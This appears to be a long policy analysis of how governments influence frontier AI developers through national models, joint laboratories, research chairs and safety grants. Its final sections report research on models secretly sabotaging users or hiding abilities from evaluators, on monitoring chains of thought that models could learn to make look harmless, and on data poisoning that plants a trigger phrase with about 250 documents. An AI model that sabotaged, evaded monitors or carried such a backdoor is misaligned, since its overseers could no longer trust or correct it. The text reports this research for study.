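In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams for an elimination contest, gave them chips and data, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. At the first review, in January 2026, it dropped two teams. One was Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had reused an image-processing component of Alibaba's Qwen model. The ministry wanted models whose developers had trained every part themselves, a requirement that Singapore's approach would not have met.

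India's government gave the start-up Sarvam AI use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Running constantly, the chips would provide about 18 million GPU-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported using for V3. Sarvam released models with 30 and 105 billion parameters in early 2026. Outsiders cannot easily judge Indian models because their developers publish results on different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against assuming that a model lacks an ability because no score has been published for it.

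If one of these companies reached the frontier, its government would have helped create a new frontier developer. That would change the industry significantly, but it would not necessarily make anyone's models safer or more open. Another strong competitor could just as easily push the others to release their models sooner.

### China's state laboratory and its open-weight companies

China's 2017 AI plan named openness as one of its principles. In 2018 the science ministry and the Beijing city government, together with leading universities and companies, backed a new laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In June 2021 BAAI announced WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3.

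WuDao's parameter count makes it sound more powerful than it was. It used a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token to only a few of the model's many smaller networks, so most of the parameters are not used for any given token. BAAI reported record results on several tests, but few outsiders could try the full model.

WuDao's researchers went on to more influential work. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led WuDao, also co-founded Zhipu AI. Zhipu's GLM models are named after a method that researchers at Tsinghua, BAAI and elsewhere published in 2021, in which a model learns by filling in missing stretches of text. Yang Zhilin, who co-wrote that paper, founded Moonshot in 2023. In 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua also used BAAI's collection of Chinese text to train GLM-130B, an important early open-weight model.

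BAAI therefore has clear links to two of the four companies that now lead in open-weight models. Its connection with the other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba, is much weaker. DeepSeek got its money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder Liang Wenfeng also runs, and Alibaba paid for Qwen itself. All four companies use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the first DeepSeek and Qwen models closely followed the design of Meta's Llama.

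BAAI's methods also had less lasting influence than the personal connections made there. By 2025 both Zhipu and Moonshot were building mixture-of-experts models that resembled DeepSeek-V3 more than the original GLM. Tang and Yang were accomplished researchers before WuDao, so they might well have started companies without it. BAAI probably gave them earlier experience with very large models, at a time when few Chinese investors would have paid for it. The broader contribution of the state is harder to separate, because the state also funds the universities where most of these companies' staff studied, and local governments invested in Zhipu.

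There is little sign that the 2017 plan's support for openness made these companies publish their parameters, and both had good reasons of their own to do so. Liang said in a 2024 interview that openness earned DeepSeek respect and helped it attract talented people. Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits when more customers run its models.

### Whether frontier developers responded

BLOOM's licence is the clearest example of a public model influencing how a frontier developer releases its models. BigScience's lawyers and researchers wrote terms that let anyone use BLOOM except for a list of harmful purposes. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted those terms in August 2022, and DeepSeek's licence of October 2023 repeats much of the same wording. DeepSeek still used that licence for V3 in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under the MIT licence,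 which bans no uses. The influence was therefore brief, and DeepSeek could hardly have stopped someone from misusing a downloaded model anyway. Researchers had also proposed licences of this kind before BigScience began.

Competition from a public model may also have encouraged Meta to relax the licence for its Llama models, though it was probably a minor reason. At the end of May 2023 a research institute funded by the Abu Dhabi government made its Falcon model free for commercial use. Seven weeks later Meta released Llama 2, which, unlike the first Llama, most companies could use commercially. The accompanying paper compared Llama 2 with Falcon. But Meta had other reasons to relax the licence. A private company, MosaicML, had released a commercially usable model in early May, and the first Llama had leaked in March.

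The timing suggests that Apertus did not drive changes in how frontier developers handle training data. In September 2025, the month Apertus came out, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books after a year in court. EU rules requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data had taken effect in August. Accounts of Apertus's first year, including EPFL's own, do not mention a frontier developer adopting its data rules, which EPFL would have had good reason to publicise. Stanford HAI's figures show that developers have become more secretive about training since BLOOM, so they did not follow the example of its detailed documentation.

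Public projects have had more effect on how companies test their models in different languages. Alibaba used INCLUDE, the test of regional knowledge in the table above, to evaluate its Qwen3 models in 2025. The test was partly a public project, led by researchers at EPFL together with the research arm of the company Cohere. Qwen3 covered 119 languages, up from 29 in the previous generation, but Alibaba sells to customers across Asia and would surely have added languages anyway.

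Iceland influenced a frontier model's training without building its own. In 2023, its government and a local language company worked with OpenAI, and about 40 volunteers corrected GPT-4's Icelandic so that OpenAI could train the model on their answers. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to do this on its own. For a country that mainly wants AI to work better in its own language, this looks much cheaper than training a competing model.

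### A "CERN for AI"

If separate national models are too small to matter at the frontier, several states could build one together. The usual example of such a collaboration is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Since 1954 its member states have shared the cost of machines that none of them would have built alone. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent in 2017. The idea has since attracted many supporters, though they often mean different things by it.

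The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed plan for a European CERN-like AI institute in 2025 and put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The European Commission launched its own pilot for such an institute in November 2025 with €107 million, about a third of one per cent of the think tank's figure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further than the think tank and proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow in stages and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Government control over access to advanced chips would give companies a strong reason to join.

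Supporters argue that a joint laboratory could keep dangerous models secure and share the benefits widely. Belfield thinks it would probably be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or between states. It could also let independent researchers examine a frontier model's internal workings, so companies could no longer dismiss the researchers' findings as true only of smaller models.

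Cost and speed are the main practical objections. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of leading models at a factor of between 2 and 3.5 a year. Suppose governments need three years to agree on a treaty, choose a site and install the chips. By then the cost of a frontier model would have risen by a factor of:

2³ = 8 to 3.5³ ≈ 43

A budget that looks generous when a programme is planned could be far too small by the time training starts. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 might need 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 30,000 times as many as Apertus, and a five-gigawatt data centre. Such forecasts are uncertain, and more efficient training methods could lower the cost for a laboratory willing to stay a year or two behind the frontier.

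The comparison with CERN also has limits. No company was racing CERN to find the Higgs boson, so the laboratory could take decades and publish everything. An AI laboratory would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and its member countries would disagree about which of them got the data centre. They would have to choose between openness and security, since publishing the parameters of a model that can break into computer networks would give it to criminals too. A public laboratory that did reach the frontier might make companies hurry.

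Belfield's version could give governments the most leverage, because they would take over decisions about training and release. It is also the least likely to happen, since the US government would have to persuade or force the country's most valuable companies to give up control of their main product. A laboratory that studied models slightly behind the frontier would have less power over companies but cost far less. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project, already does something similar on a small scale by letting researchers run remote experiments on the inner workings of large open-weight models.

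## Research chairs, training and where the people went

Research chairs use public money to fund people directly, whereas BLOOM and WuDao gave people experience as a by-product of building a model. A chair is a professor's post with protected funding, usually for several years at a time. Governments hope the funding will keep at a university a senior researcher whom a company or a foreign university would gladly hire, and that good students will come to work with that researcher. They also hope that companies will open offices nearby to hire the students, and that some of the students will start companies of their own.

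In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. Students at the universities that lost professors later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. This is good evidence that keeping a professor affects what students do later, but it doesn't show that grants keep professors at universities, or that the students will make frontier AI any safer.

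### Canada's AI chairs

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs are the core of PCAIS. CIFAR named the first 29 in 2018, and there were 80 by December 2019 (Davidson, 2019, *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*). The holders work at universities and belong to one of the three national institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. CIFAR can renew their five-year terms.

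Chairs can largely choose their own research. Martha White of Amii explains in CIFAR's *AICan*, a web page on the strategy's impact, that because the funding supports a person instead of a project, she can put students on whatever work she thinks matters most. A government that funds research this way gives up most of its control over the subject and can influence it mainly by choosing whom to fund.

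Large companies were opening AI laboratories in Canada before the strategy existed. Google announced one in Montreal in November 2016, and Microsoft bought a start-up with a laboratory there in January 2017, two months before the budget that created PCAIS. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton in July 2017, before CIFAR had named any chairs. Three University of Alberta professors, Michael Bowling, Patrick Pilarski and Richard Sutton, led that office until DeepMind closed it in 2023. They kept their university posts, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in 2026. The programme may therefore have done more to keep researchers in Canada when a company left than to attract the company.

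### What the government's evaluators found

ISED's evaluation of the second phase of PCAIS contains most of the public evidence on the chairs. Its heading is dated January 2025, which can't be right, because the evaluation covers the period up to 31 March 2025 and includes results for the 2024–25 financial year. An ISED plan from June 2025 lists the evaluation as still under way (ISED, 2025), and ISED files the finished version under 2025–26. January 2026 would fit all of these dates.

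The number of chairs rose from 113 in 2021–22 to 129 in 2023–24, close to the target of 135 by March 2026. In 2023–24 the chairs supervised 310 graduates, almost twice the target of 160, but that target was easy to meet because they had supervised 254 the year before. CIFAR's earlier report *AICan* (2023) shows that the count includes master's students and postdoctoral fellows, so there were fewer than 310 new PhDs. The institutes published 1,164 to 1,402 peer-reviewed papers a year, more than twice their target of 550.

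ISED surveyed 120 chairs to find out whether CIFAR's money had made a difference, and 72 replied. Of these, 42%, or about 30 people, said their research would not have happened without it. About half said the scope, quality or timing of their work would have suffered. 65% said involvement with CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research, and 61% said they had considered a post abroad.

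The last figure matters most for retention, but it only sets an upper limit. The number of researchers the programme kept in Canada is:

researchers kept = chairs × share who considered leaving × share of those who would have left

The programme kept between zero and about 79 researchers (129 × 0.61), depending on how many of those who considered a post abroad would have taken one. If half would have, it kept about 39. ISED did not ask how many had a firm offer from abroad, and the answer would have narrowed this range considerably.

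Even the upper limit is uncertain, because 48 chairs did not answer. About 44 of the 72 who did had considered going abroad. If none of the other 48 had, the share falls to 37% and the upper limit to 47 researchers. If all of them had, the share rises to 77% and the limit to 99. The survey covered only current chairs, so it could not show how many had already left. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in 2026, says the programme has funded over 150 researchers in total and currently funds 130. At least 20 have therefore stopped being chairs, though some may have retired or moved to other work in Canada.

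The 42% figure also does not mean that 42% of the chairs' research output was additional, because a professor who could not have done one project would usually have done another. It would be more informative to compare the chairs with professors CIFAR considered but did not appoint, as economists did with applicants for energy grants.

The 65% is better evidence of behavioural additionality, since it concerns a change in how researchers work. But ISED does not report what direction their research took. When asked how people had applied their work, 39% of the chairs mentioned health care and 9% security. The finding most relevant to frontier AI came from the interviews, where people praised the five-year funding because it lets researchers move quickly into new subjects, such as AI safety.

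### Asking people who received the money

All these answers came from people with an interest in the programme's survival. Chairs know best what they would have done without the money, but they also knew that the government would soon decide whether to renew it. ISED's 38 interviewees also had a stake in the programme: six managed it for the department, 14 were executives or board members of funded organisations, 15 were chairs or scientific advisers, and three sat on the strategy's programme committee.

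The first-phase evaluation, ISED (2022), warned that many interviewees delivered the programme or benefited from it, so their answers might be too positive. It also found double-counting and implausibly high values in researchers' self-reported data. The later evaluation lists only two limitations, the programme's immaturity and the difficulty of separating its effects from those of other policies, and does not mention bias among respondents.

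CIFAR's claims about the quality of its chairs are hard to check too. In a 2025 letter to the government, CIFAR and the three institutes ranked the chairs third in the world for research impact per researcher, behind Google and the Max Planck institutes and ahead of Stanford. CIFAR's website also ranks them third, but behind Google and Stanford, based on an unpublished analysis by the publisher Elsevier. The two rankings may use different years or measures. CIFAR also chooses people who are already successful, so their papers would probably attract many citations even without the chairs.

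### Canada's share of the elite

Canada looks much worse on one independent measure. ISED reports that the country's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10% in 2019, second only to the United States, to 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. CIFAR was appointing more chairs throughout that period.

The figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its analysts counted researchers as elite if the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had chosen their papers for a talk. The sample is small, with only 36 such papers in 2019, so a few authors in Toronto or Montreal could noticeably change Canada's share.

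The definition of elite also changed between the two years. ISED describes the elite as the top 0.5% of researchers, which matches the 2019 figures, but MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which gives the 2022 figures, describes them as roughly the top 2%. A country can have a smaller share of a larger group without losing anyone. For example, 10% of 100 researchers is 10 people, and 3% of 400 is 12.

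Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, argued that the data mostly reflected the rise of China, whose share went from almost nothing to 12%, according to The Logic's *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*. That explains only a little of the fall. If China had taken its 12% from all other countries in proportion to their size, Canada's share would have dropped from 10% to:

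10% × (1 − 0.12) = 8.8%

The rest must have come from other countries, the wider definition, chance or a real decline. Strome also accepted that Canada could not reduce its efforts to recruit and keep researchers. The ranking is poor evidence that the chairs failed, because Canada's share might have fallen further without them. But it undermines the claim that they achieved one of the programme's aims, keeping Canada near the top.

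### The funding gap of 2026 and the new strategy

In their July 2025 letter, CIFAR and the institutes warned that the chairs programme would have no money to recruit after 31 March 2026. They asked for C$186 million over ten years, as part of a C$434 million package. paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026), a Canadian Press report, gives their reasons. Academics start looking for jobs nine to twelve months ahead, so candidates for 2026–27 were already deciding. Earlier chairs had left for xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The autumn budget did not include the money, and in January 2026 the AI minister's office said it had not yet decided.

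In May CIFAR awarded its last C$24 million to 42 new and existing chairs, which brought the total to 143. Strome said there was no gap because every current chair had funding until at least March 2027 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). This was true for people who already had a chair. The shortage was also milder than the letter had suggested, since CIFAR still had money to award seven weeks after the deadline. But for almost a year CIFAR could not tell candidates whether the programme would last, which must have made a Canadian offer less attractive.

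Ottawa renewed the programme on 4 June 2026 in its new strategy, AI for All. The government will fund roughly 70 more chairs and spend C$130 million on turning the institutes' research into businesses, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The strategy describes an increase from 130 chairs to nearly 200. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* uses the more recent figure of 143 as its starting point, which would mean fewer than 60 new chairs.

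The strategy argues that Canada needs people who can build advanced models and evaluate their safety if it wants to shape the future of AI. But many of the new chairs do research far removed from frontier models. Three-quarters of the 42 positions in May went to researchers tied to Amii, which has recently looked for people outside computer science who can use AI in their own fields, and has recruited a biologist and a cognitive scientist, among others. According to McGill, the first appointments under the new strategy include two of its researchers who work on robots, one of them on safety. These appointments are a sensible way to spread the use of AI, but they make the programme less likely to influence OpenAI or Anthropic.

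### German professorships and French doctorates

Germany's 2018 strategy promised at least 100 additional AI professorships, and the federal government later said it had created them. They include a special group of Alexander von Humboldt Professorships, which the Humboldt Foundation uses to recruit leading researchers from abroad. A holder gets €3.5 million over five years for theoretical work or €5 million for experimental work. German professors usually have permanent posts, so Germany's commitment lasts longer than Canada's.

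One of these professorships went to Angela Schoellig, a roboticist who moved to the Technical University of Munich from Toronto, where she held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Her move gave Germany one more AI researcher and Canada one fewer, leaving the world total unchanged. The same objection applies to Canada's general research chairs. In August 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced over C$541 million for a scheme covering all subjects. It brought in 64 scholars, most of them from American universities (Nichols, 2026, *Canada poaches 64 global scholars in bid to bolster domestic talent pipeline*). When countries outbid one another for the same people, each can meet its target without increasing the total amount of public research.

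The clearest German influence on industry came from Björn Ommer's laboratory, which predates the new professorships. The laboratory, first at Heidelberg and then at LMU Munich, developed latent diffusion, a way of generating images with less computing power, which became the basis of Stable Diffusion in 2022. Several of the researchers then joined Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and later founded Black Forest Labs, which sells its own image models. Public research and training changed how companies build image generators, mainly by making them cheaper and easier to build.

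Since 1981, France's CIFRE scheme has subsidised companies that employ doctoral students under a university supervisor, in recent years at €14,000 a year per student for three years. It covers every subject and is open to foreign companies with French laboratories. Facebook (now Meta) used it, and in 2018 announced that its Paris AI laboratory would increase its doctoral students from 10 to 40. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix did their doctorates there, helped to build Meta's first Llama model, and left in 2023 to co-found Mistral. The French state probably paid a small part of the cost of training them, though Meta could easily have paid all of it.

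| Scheme | Public money per person |
|---|---|
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, May 2026 awards | C$571,000 on average, over five years |
| Canada's general chairs, August 2026 | About C$8.5 million, if the 64 recruits share the whole budget |
| German Humboldt Professorships in AI | €3.5–5 million, over five years |
| French CIFRE doctorates | €42,000, over three years |

Canada's AI chairs seem cheap compared with the other chair schemes. The average grant of about C$114,000 a year pays for a few students, so it seems less likely that the money alone decided whether a famous professor stayed. The network, the institutes and the students may have mattered more. In ISED's survey, 79% of chairholders valued contact with the institutes and 77% valued contact with one another.

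### How many people end up at frontier developers

Most new AI PhDs now go into industry. In its 2024 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that the share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took industry jobs rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022. The share who stayed in academia fell from 41.6% to 20.0%. "Industry" includes banks, chipmakers and start-ups, so these figures do not show how many joined frontier developers.

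No government seems to publish how many trainees from its own programmes join frontier developers. ISED's evaluators planned to survey former trainees for the 2022 evaluation but had contact details for only one small group of international fellows. The later evaluation reports the number of graduates but not where they went. If 70% of the 310 people who graduated in 2023–24 went into industry, and one in ten of those (a guess) joined a frontier developer, that would be about 22 people a year.

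More is known about the professors, because CIFAR's 2023 report lists the companies where chairs also held posts. Ten of the 122 chairs were at Google DeepMind and two were at Meta AI. The list is incomplete, giving only a university for Jimmy Ba, who had helped found xAI three months earlier, and for Roger Grosse, who was doing research at Anthropic. Including them, at least 14 chairs, or about one in nine, were working for a frontier developer while they held a publicly funded post.

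A few people can matter a great deal to a new company, and three of xAI's twelve founders came from the University of Toronto: Ba, a professor there, and Yuhuai Wu and Guodong Zhang, former doctoral students whom Grosse had supervised. The chain worked much as its designers intended until the last step, when all three helped start a frontier developer in California.

### A subsidy for the frontier

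Critics can argue that programmes like this pay part of the cost of training frontier developers' researchers. At the rate of the May 2026 awards, 129 chairs cost about C$14.7 million a year. Divided among 310 graduates, that is about C$48,000 each, on top of whatever universities and other funders spend. A frontier developer pays a good researcher many times that every year. It gets people who already know how to run experiments and owes nothing to the government that helped train them.

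The history of deep learning supports this argument. CIFAR began funding Geoffrey Hinton's network of neural-network researchers in 2004, when few others were interested in the subject. In 2012, Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, showed how well neural networks could recognise images. Google bought their company the next year, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. Canada's public funding of AI researchers helped to create deep learning, and so may have affected the frontier more before 2017 than it has since.

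The subsidy is easy to exaggerate. Frontier developers can hire physicists and mathematicians and train them, and many of the 310 graduates would have found another supervisor without the chairs. Training also produces published research and university teachers, as well as employees for OpenAI. But speeding up the companies even slightly is a drawback for a government that wants safer AI.

### People with other priorities

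Supporters can reply that these researchers will build frontier models somewhere, and that the public is better off if some of them trained in places that value openness and caution. Their training can change a company's decisions only if they have different priorities from their colleagues, keep those priorities after joining, and have enough authority to act on them.

David Duvenaud is probably the best example. He holds a chair at the Vector Institute, took leave from the University of Toronto to work at Anthropic, and led a team there that tests models for dangerous behaviour. In 2024 the team published tests of whether a model could secretly sabotage the people using it, for example by steering them towards bad decisions or hiding its abilities from evaluators. Anthropic's later safety reports on new models also cover sabotage, though with newer tests. This is the kind of change in a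 company's routine that Gök recommends looking for. But Anthropic already wanted such tests and would probably have developed them without Duvenaud, though perhaps later. He was also a professor before the chairs programme began, so CIFAR deserves only part of any credit he is due.

Joelle Pineau, who held a chair at Mila and led much of Meta's AI research, had more influence over release. She had helped introduce a checklist at NeurIPS that asks authors to share their code and describe their experiments properly. In 2022, when Meta published a large language model with a log of the problems its engineers had met in training, she told *MIT Technology Review* that she worked there because of the company's commitment to open science. But Meta had favoured open research since it set up its laboratory in 2013, and Pineau joined in 2017, before CIFAR named its first chairs. Her case is better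 evidence that Meta attracted people who shared its approach than that a publicly funded professor changed it.

The same kind of selection probably explains many careers. Researchers who worry about safety tend to choose companies that already employ people like them, where they add skill without changing the company's priorities much. Training at a publicly funded institute does not make someone cautious. In July 2025 xAI, which Ba helped lead, launched Grok 4 without the safety report that other frontier developers usually publish. It published one the next month, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised the company.

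A chair may matter more when its holder wants to leave a company. Someone with a secure university post can turn down a task, resign, or criticise a former employer without ending their career. Duvenaud returned to Toronto and in January 2025 co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper arguing that even gradual progress in AI could leave people with little control over their societies. Hugo Larochelle left Google to run Mila's research. Government testers such as AISI recruit from the same group. Companies that know their researchers can leave have some reason to listen to them, but nobody has measured how often this changes companies' decisions.

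CIFAR does not try to favour one use of its money over the other. In May 2026 it renewed Duvenaud's chair and that of Jeff Clune, who had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build AI that can improve itself. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion in its first funding round, according to Hemmadi. A government that wanted more influence could pay for more chairs in safety, or ask chairholders who take company posts to keep some time for independent research.

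It could also search developers' papers and safety reports for its graduates' names, then ask those graduates which tests or safeguards they introduced and who resisted them.

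## Publicly funded safety research and whether developers use it

Researchers outside a frontier developer can influence it by publishing a method that its engineers want to use. AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, resist misuse, and fail in ways that people can notice and correct. It includes alignment (giving a model the aims its developers intended), interpretability, and AI control (limiting the damage a model could do if its aims turn out to be wrong).

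### Why companies may spend too little on safety

A company that funds safety research pays the whole cost but shares the benefits with its rivals and the public. For example, a method for detecting deception might cost £10 million to develop and prevent £100 million of harm, of which £6 million would have fallen on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. The company would lose £4 million by developing it, although society as a whole would gain £90 million.

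Safety research also uses chips that the company could use for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main scenario, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits, which are very hard to check. In the model, a regulator rather than the company wants to reduce the risk.

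Companies pay for safety research that improves their products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly out of concern about safety, and it became a normal part of training because it made chatbots more useful. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on 323 dated events, counts 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Public money probably makes more difference to safety problems that companies have less commercial reason to work on.

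### British grants

AISI runs the largest government grant scheme for alignment, the Alignment Project. It made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed, so the money is only partly public. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get cloud computing and advice from AISI's scientists.

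The February announcement promised a second round in the summer. On a later web page, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The first projects are less than a year old, so few could have influenced a developer yet.

AISI also awarded 20 Systemic Safety Grants for research on how AI might disrupt services such as banking and electricity. A third scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* asks applicants to the fund to propose research that would not happen without the money. When AISI decides whether to fund a project, it has little evidence of this additionality beyond the applicant's word.

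Britain's largest single investment in AI safety research is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. The original 2024 plan was to put a mathematical "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. For a power grid, for example, engineers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of safe behaviour, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then propose a way of running the grid, with a proof that it met the specification. The plan would take effect only if a small, trusted program checked the proof and found it valid.

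ARIA hoped that demonstrations of this method would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through such gatekeepers. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for a team that would have developed specialised AI for the programme. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He therefore thought commercial models would soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million into software tools for writing and checking proofs.

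ARIA has been unusually frank about the rest of the plan. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, accepts that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that progress at the frontier disproved the idea that developers might keep high-risk AI off the open market. The programme now concentrates on proving that software for critical systems is secure. It may succeed at this before it ends in 2027, but so far ARIA has changed its own plans in response to frontier developers much more than it has influenced theirs.

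Dalrymple also suggested that frontier companies could use ARIA's open-source tools to train models, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. Publicly funded work would then contribute directly to training. It would also make models better at mathematics and programming, and companies would probably value that more than the extra safety.

### Canadian and American grants

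Canada's government gave CIFAR C$27 million for a research programme at the new Canadian AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). Ten of the awards were one-year Catalyst Grants of C$100,000 (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The programme's work includes a tool that helps charities and campaign groups detect disinformation, safeguards for users of companion chatbots, and a study of how reliable 11 leading models are.

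The Canadian programme's directors chose to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). A study of 11 commercial models could still interest their developers. For alignment research, Canada has mostly joined Britain's Alignment Project, in which four Canadian projects will each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

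In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects under a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Most of the projects NSF lists concern machines such as self-driving cars, robots and power systems. Only two deal with generative AI. One, at Harvard, studies theoretical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and the other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, studies how to enforce safety rules in the text a model generates. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave $5 million towards the programme, which NSF has since archived.

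### How the public share compares

The table adds up the main research budgets, converted at about $1.33 to the pound and 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar. It leaves out AISI's two smaller schemes. The NSF figure is the $20 million that *A genealogy of AI safety* gives for the agency, minus Open Philanthropy's $5 million.

| Programme | Budget | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, 2024–27 | £59 million | $78 million |
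| Alignment Project, including private contributions | £27 million | $36 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute research programme | C$27 million | $19 million |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total | | $148 million |

Philanthropists gave far more in 2025 alone than these budgets provide over several years. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety that year and will donate $1 billion in 2026. Donations from all the funders it lists total about $554 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses, some donations are counted twice, and the money also pays for policy work and training. Even if the true 2025 figure were half as large, it would exceed everything in the table.

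*A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. But it counts only grants that could be itemised, which leaves out a lot of private giving. Its $159 million figure for AISI also seems to include the initial £100 million for Britain's expert taskforce, and much of that money was for the government's own staff and testing.

Frontier developers do not publish what they spend on safety research, and there seems to be no reliable outside estimate in dollars. Anthropic has come closest to disclosing its spending. It estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not be typical, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. But even a small share of a company's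 budget can be a large sum. If OpenAI spent 1% of its roughly $21 billion of third-quarter operating costs on safety research, that would be $210 million in three months, nearly six times the Alignment Project's funding.

The public contribution looks bigger when measured by headcount. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, a loose estimate that implies a few hundred people. AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

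### Three results that reached developers

AISI's own researchers have published for longer than its grant holders, so their work offers a better chance of finding an effect on developers.

One example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have asked for safety cases for decades. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced projects on safety cases for frontier AI in August 2024, and in November published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, according to its blog. Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in February 2025, and an internal governance body must now judge the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities.

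That change to a release routine came six months after AISI took up the subject. But independent researchers had proposed safety cases for AI in March 2024, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had come from DeepMind, so either organisation could have got the idea from the other. Google DeepMind also assesses its own safety case. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, it is unclear who at the company can stop a launch independently of its executives.

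AISI also helped make the case for monitoring models' reasoning. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and software can search these steps for signs of cheating. In July 2025 a group of researchers warned that developers could easily lose this ability, for instance by training models to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. One of the two lead authors worked at AISI, and the other authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group asked developers to measure how well each model's reasoning can be monitored and to publish the results in the model's system card, the safety report released with it.

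OpenAI published a set of such tests that December. Its researchers had raised the same problem in March, so it would probably have built the tests without AISI. The joint paper may have mattered more as a public agreement among competitors, none of which wants to be the only one to give up a training method that improves its models. AISI has continued the work through a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which also gives each access to the other's data (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). Some experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute doubt that monitoring is enough, since detecting bad behaviour does not prevent it.

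The third result concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents online hoping a developer will train on them. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of the subject. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough to teach this behaviour at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

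Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study gives developers a good reason to look for small numbers of malicious documents. It is less clear whether the same number would work on a frontier model or produce behaviour more dangerous than gibberish. Developers keep their data filters secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic or any other developer changed them in response.

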